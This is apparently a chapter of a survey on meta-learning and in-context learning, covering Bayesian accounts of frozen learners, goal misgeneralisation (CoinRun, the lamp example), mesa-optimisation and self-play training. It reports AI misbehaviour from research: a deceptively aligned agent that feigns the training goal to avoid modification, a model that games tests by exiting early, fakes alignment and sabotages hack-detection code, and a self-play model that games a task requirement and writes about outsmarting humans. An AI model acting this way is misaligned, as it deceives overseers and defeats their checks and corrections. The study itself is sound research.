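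$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tosses so far. In words: average the predictions for all the possible coins, and count each coin in proportion to how probable the tosses have made it. This is Bayes' rule at work. The probabilities before the first toss, known as the prior, are the frequencies of the coins in training. No engineer programs the rule, since the training data already follow it.

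If training covers every bias equally, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *h* heads in *n* tosses. Eight heads in ten give 9/12, or 0.75. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on ten-toss sequences from such coins. When they plotted its hidden states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid that closely resembled that of a machine that counts heads and tails.

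Now suppose the training coins all have a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, in equal numbers. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After six heads and four tails the odds are 16 to 1, and the ideal prediction is

$$\frac{16 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.2}{17} \approx 0.76$$

The prediction depends only on how many more heads than tails have come up, and not on the total number of tosses:

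| Tosses so far | Prediction after training on every bias | Prediction after training on 0.2 and 0.8 only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 heads in 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 6 heads in 10 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 51 heads in 100 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The second predictor does badly on a fair coin, and more tosses make its predictions worse. After 1,000 tosses, the gap between heads and tails averages about 25, enough to keep the prediction almost exactly at 0.8 or 0.2. Training included no fair coins, so the predictor gives them a prior of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. Ortega and colleagues' proof that the predictions converge on the truth assumes that the true source was among the training sources.

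*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the general problem that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in a new situation as if the uncertainty were known, so it takes no extra care with things outside its training. The paper proposes changing the meta-training, and in standard decision experiments the retrained agents behaved differently when they lacked knowledge.

Wang and colleagues measured how the prior influenced trained agents. They trained some on pairs of arms whose payout rates always added up to 1, so pulling either arm gave information about both. These agents did about as well as the Gittins index on such pairs. On pairs with unrelated payout rates, they did worse than an agent trained on unrelated pairs.

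In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks with known optimal solutions, and the networks' outputs were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones. A network could give Bayesian answers without keeping anything like a Bayesian record, so the researchers also fitted a translation from each network's hidden states to the states of the optimal machine, such as its counts of heads and tails. The translated states led to the same outputs.

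The translation sometimes failed in the opposite direction. The optimal machine treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same state because the order of tosses is irrelevant. A trained network may give them different states, since nothing in its training penalises redundant distinctions. Mikulik and colleagues also found that even untrained networks often matched the optimal machine's states closely, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state. A close match between states is therefore weak evidence unless the outputs also match.

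Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, reached a similar view from several small experiments. They argue that the hidden state acts as a belief state, a running summary of which task the agent is probably facing.

This gives an engineer a way to inspect the learner, at least on small problems where somebody can work out the optimal machine. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) states two conditions for the Bayesian account to hold. The network must be expressive enough, and training must find the best possible weights. Nobody can confirm the second condition for a large language model.

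### Gradient descent without weight changes

The Bayesian account describes which predictions come out, but leaves open what computation produces them. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2022 that transformers run something like gradient descent on the examples in their input. Simple algebra shows how this is possible. Suppose the task is to predict *y* as *w*·*x*, starting from *w* = 0. One gradient step of size α on the squared error gives $w = \alpha \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for a new input, $x_q$, is then

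$$\hat{y}_q = \alpha \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

A layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the attention in real transformers, can compute exactly this sum. It compares the new input with each example and adds up the examples' answers, each scaled by how strongly its example matches. With the examples *x* = 1, *y* = 2 and *x* = 2, *y* = 4, and α = 0.1, both the gradient step and the attention layer predict 3 for *x* = 3. The right answer is 6, and further layers can take further steps. The *w* in this calculation exists only in the network's activity, not in its stored weights, and disappears with the input.

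Wu, Wang and Yao (2025) report in *Why In-Context Learning Models are Good Few-Shot Learners?* that several groups have shown that linear transformers, a simplified kind, learn a refined form of gradient descent when trained on linear regression, and that theorists can write down the resulting weights. They add that this setting is far removed from real use, and that no richer setting can yet be explained as clearly.

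The evidence is mixed for trained language models. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that attention turns the examples into "meta-gradients" and applies them to the model, as if it had been fine-tuned. They compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning on real tasks and found that the two behaved similarly by several measures. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues objected in 2023 that the order of the examples affects the two differently. Reordering the examples may change a language model's answer, even though it doesn't change the sum above.

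Wu and colleagues add to the doubt with experiments in which transformers built procedures to suit their training data instead of simply following a known method, gradient-based or otherwise. Similar behaviour is also weak evidence that two systems use the same mechanism. On linear regression, a suitable number of gradient steps gives nearly the Bayesian answer, so a transformer whose predictions fit one account well supports both.

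If language models did run gradient descent on their inputs, engineers might be able to trace what the models learn in context back to particular examples, as with MAML. On present evidence, they can't count on being able to do this.

### How far the learning reaches

The predictor trained on two coins will never learn to predict a third. Real networks can be more flexible, and how flexible they are seems to depend on the variety of their training tasks. Allan Raventós and colleagues showed this in 2023 with transformers trained on linear regression. When training covered few distinct tasks, the transformer treated every new problem as if it came from the training set, as the two-coin predictor does. Beyond a certain number of tasks, it solved unfamiliar problems about as well as ridge regression, a standard method suited to the whole range of possible tasks.

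The second result conflicts with the strict Bayesian account. An exact Bayesian learner considers only the tasks in its finite training set, however many there are. The transformer generalised beyond them because it fell short of the optimum for its training data. This helps designers who want a system to handle new tasks, but it makes the outcome of training harder to predict, because the frequencies of the training tasks don't by themselves determine which kind of learner will emerge.

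DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, also from 2023, applied the scheme of RL² at a much larger scale. Its designers replaced the recurrent network with a transformer and trained it across a vast range of simulated three-dimensional worlds with different rules. An automatic procedure favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. With its weights frozen, the agent adapted to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people did. Hoppmann and Scholz treat it as the culmination of work running from the early meta-learners through RL², and also credit distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The unfamiliar tasks still came from the same simulated universe as the training tasks, so the result shows that the agent could adapt to a wide range of tasks within a family that DeepMind had designed.

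Wu and colleagues tested the limits of such a family more directly. They generated three types of classification problem, each with a known best method. A transformer trained on one type learned that type's best method and drew the same boundaries between classes. A transformer trained on all three at once came close to the best method on each, which no single hand-designed method did.

Other researchers had taken results like this as a sign that the transformer picks the right method from a stored set. To test this, Wu and colleagues tried a fourth type of problem, in which the class of a point depends on its distance from the centre. A transformer that could only choose among the three methods should fail on these problems, but this one could solve them. However, its performance varied with how the input points were distributed, even on familiar types of problem, which would not happen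 if it had learned a fully general method. They conclude that the transformer fits its training distribution, and that this limits how far it generalises.

### What a test of frozen weights covers

A laboratory can store a model's weights, publish a hash of the file, and prove a year later that the weights are unchanged. That proof is little help in predicting how the model will behave after a long run of new experience.

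The two coin predictors show how a short test can mislead. After any sequence of up to two tosses, their predictions differ by at most 0.015, so a tester who stopped there would conclude that they were practically the same. But after 51 heads in 100 tosses, one predicts 0.51 and the other 0.76. The difference comes entirely from the training tasks, and to find it the tester would need a record of those tasks or a much longer test.

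Testing a network on every sequence of up to 20 coin tosses would take about two million checks. An ideal predictor ignores the order of the tosses and has only 231 states, one for each possible count of heads and tails, so 231 checks would cover everything it can do. But the networks in Mikulik and colleagues' study did not always ignore order, so a tester can't safely assume that 231 checks are enough. Language models have vastly more possible inputs, and nobody has a list of their states.

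The theory does not cover episodes longer than those used in training. Ortega and colleagues point out that accuracy then depends on how well the network happens to generalise. Measurements so far are fairly reassuring for small extensions. Mikulik and colleagues' example networks, trained on 20 steps, still behaved almost optimally over 30. When Duan and colleagues gave their maze agent five attempts instead of two, its average path grew from 39.1 steps on the second attempt to 43.9 on the fifth, which was still shorter than on the first. A test limited to two attempts would not have revealed this slight decline.

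These gaps matter more as people rely more on learning after training. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a shift in language models from learning during training towards learning while in use. A safety test made up of single short questions examines such a model when it has had little chance to learn from use. Testing its later behaviour requires repeating the test after long and varied histories, including some unlike anything in its training.

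Learning is easier to undo when the weights are frozen than when the learner changes them. An operator can erase everything the inner loop has learned, useful or harmful, by clearing the hidden state or starting a fresh input, unless the system has also saved notes to a file that it will read next time. The operator still has to notice that something has gone wrong, and checking the weights for changes won't reveal the problem because they stay the same.

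## The goal a trained learner pursues

Clearing a frozen network's hidden state doesn't change its weights, and the outer loop may have built into them a tendency to pursue a particular goal in every task. Designers write the training objective, not this goal, and the outer loop keeps whatever weights score well on that objective.

### A lamp above the right box

Suppose each task is a room with two boxes. One box gives a point every time the agent opens it, the other gives nothing, and a lamp shines above the one that gives points. The agent has ten tries per room and, as in RL², its network receives the last reward as an input. The agent trains in 1,000 rooms.

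The outer loop might produce a learner that seeks reward. It opens the lit box first and would switch to the other if it got nothing. Or it might produce a learner that seeks light and opens the lit box whatever happens. Because the lit box always pays in training, the reward seeker never has to switch. Both learners take the same actions in every room, so their scores can't favour either. The difference appears only when the engineers put the lamp above the wrong box:

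| Learner | 1,000 training rooms | Changed room, first try | Changed room, all ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward | 10,000 points | 0 | 9 |
| Seeks light | 10,000 points | 0 | 0 |

The Bayesian account of in-context learning doesn't determine which learner training will produce. Every lit box in the training rooms gave a reward, so if a lit box later gives none, the formula for the ideal prediction after that divides zero by zero. The outcome depends on the network's inductive bias and on chance, such as the random weights at the start of training.

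*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people intend, from goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that looks correct in training but proves wrong in use. The light seeker is a case of goal misgeneralisation, because the reward was correct in every training room.

### The argument from learned search

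*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard argument that training can produce a system with a goal of its own. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. If training turns a network into an optimiser, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser searches because searching helps with some other task, such as finding a way through a maze. VeLO is different because its assigned task is to optimise other networks.

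Their argument starts from how training selects:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{train}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{own}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

The outer loop picks the weights θ whose behaviour, $\pi_\theta$, does best on the training objective. The network then picks its behaviour by an objective of its own, $O_{\text{own}}$. Because the training objective does not include $O_{\text{own}}$, training affects $O_{\text{own}}$ only through the behaviour that $O_{\text{own}}$ leads to.

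The next premise is that search pays off when tasks are varied. Hubinger and colleagues measure effort in bits, one for each halving of the set of candidate policies. The outer loop has *P* bits to spend across *N* situations that each need a different policy. It can spend them all on ready-made habits, or spend *f*(*x*) of them on building a network that does *x* bits of searching for itself in each situation. The best choice is

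$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

In an invented example, *P* is 1,000, and building a network that can do 5 bits of search uses 400 of it. With 10 situations, habits alone provide 100 bits for each, while the searching network provides 65. With 1,000 situations, habits provide 1 bit and the searching network provides 5.6. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They also expect memory to make search easier to learn. The outer loops that trained the frozen learners supplied both conditions, a wide range of tasks and a network with memory.

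According to the paper, many objectives also fit the training record, and the wrong ones may be easier to learn. In its example, evolution selected for the spread of genes, but people care about food and pain, which are far simpler to track. Even a record that shows the right objective may not help. If pressing a button turns on a light ten seconds later, and the reward comes only with the light, the delay shows that the reward is for the light. But an agent that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light, so the outer loop, which scores only behaviour, gives both the same score.

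Outside training, a searcher competently follows its own objective. In the most worrying version, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, it also hides that this objective differs from the training objective. Their example is an agent that crosses a small grid five times. The training objective is to reach corner A, the agent's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible, and training can change the agent only after each of the first two runs. If the agent goes to B on the first run, training replaces its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and to B on the rest, it reaches B three times. To reason this way, the agent would need a goal that extends across weight updates, some model of the training objective, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end.

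The argument combines three claims that need separate evidence: that a system searches internally, that it has a stable goal, and that this goal differs from the training objective. A chess program with a hand-written search and scoring rule searches, but its designers wrote the goal. The light seeker has the wrong goal, but it may not search and may only have a reflex that turns it towards bright pixels. A transformer that ran gradient steps on the examples in its input would be optimising something, but what it optimised would change with every input.

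Hubinger and colleagues considered RL² and the agents from Wang and colleagues to be the closest existing work to mesa-optimisers. They called their own analysis "still only speculative".

### Agents that kept their skills

The first experiments tested the mismatch but did not address internal search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels of CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right beside a wall during training, but it was elsewhere in the test levels. The agents still ran and jumped well in the test levels, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

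When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most about 2% of its score across all the training levels, so a small difference in score was enough to change what the agents learned to pursue.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what had replaced the coin as the agent's goal. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions touching the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change those estimates. The agent's behavior and its critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful,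 the agent went out of its way to collect them all, and occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that the agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it had mostly been touching coins by accident. They also found the problem in other kinds of system. One agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were nearly always present in its 25-step training episodes, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. A test no longer than the training episodes would have missed this. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have the problem.

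The closest match to the light seeker is an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. It had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and a partner that knew the order usually led the way. Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, although its input included every loss of points, and it scored lower than it would have by standing still.

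The same thing can happen with frozen weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of arithmetic in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "always ask something first". Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their cases to go wrong, so the cases show that goal misgeneralisation happens but are little evidence of how often.

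### Language models that learned to cheat

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a close analogue of CoinRun in language models. The correct answer to every multiple-choice question in the training set was option A. The labels were accurate, but the models learned to choose answers by position, and their behaviour also shifted on data outside the training set.

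In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much broader shift in a model that had learned reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. They gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew it could cheat on. One hack ended the program early with a success code, so all the tests seemed to pass.

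The model learned to hack its reward, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that the coding training had never rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and faked agreement with its trainers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacks, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

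The hacking came from a misspecified reward that reinforced cheating, while the spread to sabotage was a failure of generalisation. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses such results alongside goal misgeneralisation, and notes that fine-tuning on data as different as harmful advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes has also made models broadly misaligned.

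As one remedy, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to hack, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Two models could therefore earn their reward by the same kind of cheating and generalise very differently depending on their instructions, which is strong evidence that the score alone doesn't determine what a model learns. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers had supplied the knowledge of hacks and picked the vulnerable tasks.

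### Objections and replies

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and that an agent need not come to value reward itself. He counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses, for example, reward without pizza over pizza without reward, and he doubts that training will generally produce one. He later restricted the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without a learned model of the world.

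The CoinRun experiment supports his view. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO, one of these methods, and it ran past the coin even though collecting it would have earned reward. Even so, the agent did not learn the goal its designers intended, which was to collect the coin.

Other algorithms may behave differently. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern Branwen's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. An agent that predicts reward and plans to maximise the prediction is an obvious candidate. Meta-trained agents could be another, because an outer loop like RL²'s favours networks that use reward as information. But the agent that followed its partner around the spheres also received its rewards as input and didn't act on them.

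Turner has also argued that reward hacking in language models doesn't refute his view. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended solution, which is different from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake.

A separate objection is that a network may have no single, stable goal, only many habits that are each tied to certain contexts. The CoinRun agent fits this view because its actions and value estimates implied different goals. Anthropic's model also fits, because it behaved well in chat but badly as an agent.

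Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how consistent such preferences are. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents were trained in two stages, with a different goal in each. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. An agent's choices between some pairs helped predict its choices between others. A single score per object predicted which of the two the agent chose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, although nothing in training required such consistency.

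Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. A simple model predicted the agents' preferences well from the training history alone. This is encouraging for designers, who want to know what a sequence of training stages will produce before they run it. But the mazes were only 8 by 8 squares, and an agent can rank objects consistently without internal search.

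It is also not yet clear which features agents will favour. Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

Critics have also attacked the premise that wrong goals outnumber right ones. In its general form, described in *counting arguments in ai safety*, the argument is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to this reasoning as a case for scheming AI. They argue that it would also predict that neural networks always overfit, since most functions that fit the training data fail on other data. Yet trained networks often generalise well. Defenders reply that researchers had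 to discover the techniques that prevent overfitting, and have not yet found equivalent techniques for goals.

I think the critics are right that the count alone gives no probability, since an inductive bias makes some goals much more likely than others. But in CoinRun the bias favoured the wrong goal, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

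A poor score in a new situation doesn't show that a learner has the wrong goal, because it may have lost the skill to reach the right one. For example, when Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Lost skill doesn't explain why the agent followed the wrong partner, since following it around every obstacle took plenty of skill.

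Langosco and colleagues turned this contrast into a calculation that compares how well two explanations predict a path. One explanation is an agent heading for some square, and the other is a device that reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. They tried the calculation on paths they had constructed in a simple grid. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for paths to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a policy that had only memorised a route and wandered at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

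Shah and colleagues add a condition that engineers can test on larger systems. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could have done the intended task, meaning that a better prompt or a little fine-tuning would quickly get it to do so. If it has to learn the task almost from scratch, it lacked the skill. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives another way to distinguish the two kinds of failure in agents that plan. A more accurate model of the world should reduce failures of skill, but it can make matters worse if the goal is wrong, because the agent plans more competently towards that goal.

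A language model's own explanation is much weaker evidence. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* describes a 2023 experiment in which the answer to every example in the prompt was A. The models then argued for A on new questions without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. The paper also cites a 2026 study of reasoning models that followed misleading hints. In 55.4% of those cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its working but not in its answer, while it did the reverse in only 0.5%. Inspectors who read the working will therefore catch more than those who read only the answers, but they may still miss the real cause.

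The most direct test is to separate the intended goal from its likely substitutes, as the engineers did by moving the lamp. But somebody has to think of the right substitute first, and Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world stay fixed throughout training. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a partial solution, which still requires designers to supply levels where the coin has moved. Its agent kept learning in those levels without any information about reward and generalised correctly to the coin.

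## Systems that choose what to learn from

Langosco and colleagues chose the levels their CoinRun agents trained on, and changed what the agents pursued by moving the coin in 2% of them. Engineers still make most choices about what a system learns from. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes an assembly line of specialists who collect, format and select data for each stage of training, and argues that an autonomous learner should do this work itself. Some systems already do part of it, from programs that pick which examples people should label to language models that write their own exercises.

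### Choosing the question

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature above which a glue fails, to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each test uses up a sample and gives one label, "holds" or "fails". If the laboratory picks temperatures at random, neighbouring tests lie about 1/*n* apart after *n* tests, so it needs on the order of 1,000 tests. A learner that chooses the temperatures needs about 10. It tests 0.5 first, then 0.75 if the glue held or 0.25 if it failed, and so on. Each test halves the range where the threshold can lie, so after ten tests that range is 1/1,024 wide.

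In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, for the threshold problem, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels when examples are random, but only log(1/ε) when the learner chooses them.

Most problems have no obvious midpoint, so the learner needs a way to compare questions. A common score is the expected information gain, which *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) defines as the average reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

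$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid x)}\big[H[p(\theta\mid y,x)]\big] = H[p(y\mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big]$$

Here θ is the unknown threshold, *x* the question, *y* the answer and *H* the entropy in bits. The first version compares the uncertainty about θ before and after the answer, averaged over the answers the learner expects. *Bayesian Active Learning for Censored Regression* (2024) uses this comparison to choose which example to label. The second version gives the same number by taking the uncertainty about the answer and subtracting what would remain if the learner already knew θ.

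If the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of 1,024 places, the learner starts with 10 bits of uncertainty. A test in the middle gives 1 bit of information. A test at the very edge gives about 0.011 bits, because the learner can already guess the answer.

Wrong labels can remove much of this advantage. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten answers are right in only 35% of searches, and a single wrong answer discards the half that contains the threshold. *Active Learning* (2020) notes that binary search works badly with even a little noise. A learner that knows the error rate can allow for it. Each middle test then gains about 0.53 bits, so the search still takes only roughly 19 tests at best. But if designers know only the overall error rate, not where the errors fall, the guaranteed saving is at best a constant factor, according to *Activized Learning* (2011).

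The advantage can also disappear even when the test results contain no noise. Suppose the glue fails only in one band, 0.001 wide, somewhere on the scale. Almost every test comes back "holds" and rules out only one of 1,000 possible places, so choosing the tests helps very little. *Active Learning* reports that in two or more dimensions, the worst case again needs on the order of 1/ε labels. *Activized Learning* notes that confirming an answer can be harder than finding it. A learner that assumes no bad band exists may be right immediately, but it needs about 1,000 tests to prove it.

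Designers also can't treat chosen data as a random sample. The ten tests cluster around the threshold, so the share that failed can't be used to estimate how often the glue will fail in use. That estimate requires a separate random sample.

### Curiosity and the unpredictable screen

A reinforcement-learning agent may go a long time without any reward, and until it gets one, it has no signal for which actions are worth trying. A curiosity reward is a bonus that guides the agent in the meantime. In the simplest version, the agent predicts what it will observe next, and the bonus equals its prediction error. As a place becomes predictable, the bonus there fades, so the agent moves on to new places.

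This fails if something stays unpredictable. Suppose a room has a lever that always turns on a light, and a screen that shows black or white at random. The agent's prediction is a probability, and its error is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome. The prediction for the lever starts at 0.5 and moves halfway to the truth after each visit, while the best prediction for the screen remains 0.5.

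| Visit | Lever: error | Lever: drop in error | Screen: error | Screen: drop in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that gets a bonus for prediction error stops returning to the lever after one visit and can spend the rest of its time at the screen. Yuri Burda and colleagues tested a version of this problem in 2018 by putting a television in a simulated maze and letting the agent change the channel. The agent then took much longer to learn to get through the maze.

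In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed fixing this by rewarding learning progress, the drop in error that comes from learning. The agent then gets no reward from the screen, and the lever gives a reward only until the agent has learned how it works. The second version of the information-gain formula leads to the same result. Someone who knew exactly how the screen worked would be just as uncertain as the agent about what it will show, so the formula's two terms cancel.

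But progress is harder to measure than error. Chance fluctuations can look like learning. An agent may also make no progress on a task because it hasn't yet learned a skill the task depends on, and may drop the task too early.

### Exploration that nobody wrote

Designers can add a curiosity bonus to make an agent explore, but meta-learning can produce exploration without one. The outer loop scores the agent on all the reward it collects in a task, so early exploration can raise the score when what the agent learns brings more reward later.

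Suppose each task offers two levers and ten pulls. Lever A always gives 0.6 points. Lever B gives 1 point on every pull in half of the tasks and nothing in the other half. An agent that always pulls A scores 6 points. An agent that tries B first and then keeps to the better lever scores 10 points in half of the tasks and 5.4 in the rest, or 7.7 on average. An outer loop like RL²'s therefore favours weights that try B first, even though B's first pull gives 0.1 points less than A's on average. Wang and colleagues' agent learned to pull the arm with the clue first for the same reason.

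Designers still shape the strategy by choosing the length of the tasks and the task distribution. With only one pull per task, the best agent always takes A. With ten pulls, it still always takes A if B pays in fewer than about 13% of the training tasks. If B pays in 5% of tasks during training but in half of them after release, the agent will keep pulling A and never discover the change, because pulling A gives it no information about B.

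### A model that sets its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote the problems it learned from. Some other models also write their own training text, but here a Python program decided which answers were correct. Each task consisted of a short program, an input and an output. The model had to predict the output, find an input that produced a given output, or write a program that fit several examples. Self-play started from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

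The same model plays two roles, proposer and solver. For the first two kinds of task, the proposer reads six earlier tasks and writes a program and an input that should differ from them. Python then runs the program twice. The task enters the pool only if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of forbidden modules and gives the same output both times. The solver then tries the task, and Python checks its answers. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, while the proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate, $\bar{r}$:

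$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1\\ 1-\bar{r} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Finally, a reinforcement-learning update changes the weights that both roles share. Training the solver changes the policy *h*, and training the proposer changes the bias *B*.

The formula rewards the proposer most for tasks the solver can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty, neither trivial nor impossible. The reward rises as the solver's success rate falls, but is zero if the solver never succeeds. Zhao and colleagues estimate the success rate from eight attempts, so a task the solver gets right four times gives the proposer a reward of 0.5, and one it gets right only once gives 0.875. The success rate stands in for learning progress, which would take a lot of computation to measure for every task.

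The scores below are average percentages on standard coding and mathematics tests, for models with 7 billion weights:

| Model | Human-selected training tasks | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before self-play | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after self-play | none | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 coding | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| ORZ | 57,000 mathematics and science | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

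The comparison models started from other variants of Qwen2.5-7B, so a lead of a point or two proves little. The gain in mathematics is more striking because self-play used only code, though the best model trained on human-selected mathematics problems still scored higher, at 45.8. The overall gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 13.2 at 14 billion.

"Zero data" applies only to this stage, because the model had already trained on a vast amount of human text and code. It is also unclear how much the model gained from learning to set exercises. In a test on the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, self-play raised the overall score from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer, the score still reached 45.4.

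In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) removed the earlier training too. They started two models from random weights, one to write programs and the other to predict the bytes those programs produce. The second model's loss on natural data, which neither model had trained on, fell predictably with more computing power. They present this as a proof of concept.

Self-play improved Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, by only 3.2 points, and the trained model produced some worrying reasoning. In one passage, the stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They mention several such cases and conclude that the method still needs oversight. But they don't report how often such passages appeared or whether the model also produced them before self-play, so it isn't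 clear that self-play was the cause.

The proposer also got around a requirement meant to make the tasks harder. The researchers required new programs to build on older ones, but the proposer often wrote programs that just returned the older program's output.

### What longer runs and missing checks revealed

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) follows this line of work from Absolute Zero to R-Zero, which also starts without human tasks, and Agent0, which extends the method to agents that use tools. The paper treats stability as the central problem.

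In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), Pu, Weng and colleagues looked for the source of the instability by varying the rewards and the check that admits tasks to the pool. Their model, which had 4 billion weights, initially predicted program outputs with an accuracy of about 0.14. With the check, accuracy rose to between 0.67 and 0.71, even when the solver's reward depended only on agreement among its own answers. Without the check, accuracy fell below 0.01 under all four combinations of rewards.

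The runs without a check failed in two ways. When agreement earned the reward, the solver settled on giving the same wrong answer every time. When correct answers earned it, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output could vary from run to run, and the solver had nothing reliable to learn. In a simpler language where every program has exactly one output, runs with a reward for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy without the check. (Self-directed programs needed outside judges long before language models: Ren and colleagues recall that EURISKO, a 1980s program that revised its own problem-solving rules, depended on its user to discard the bad ones.)

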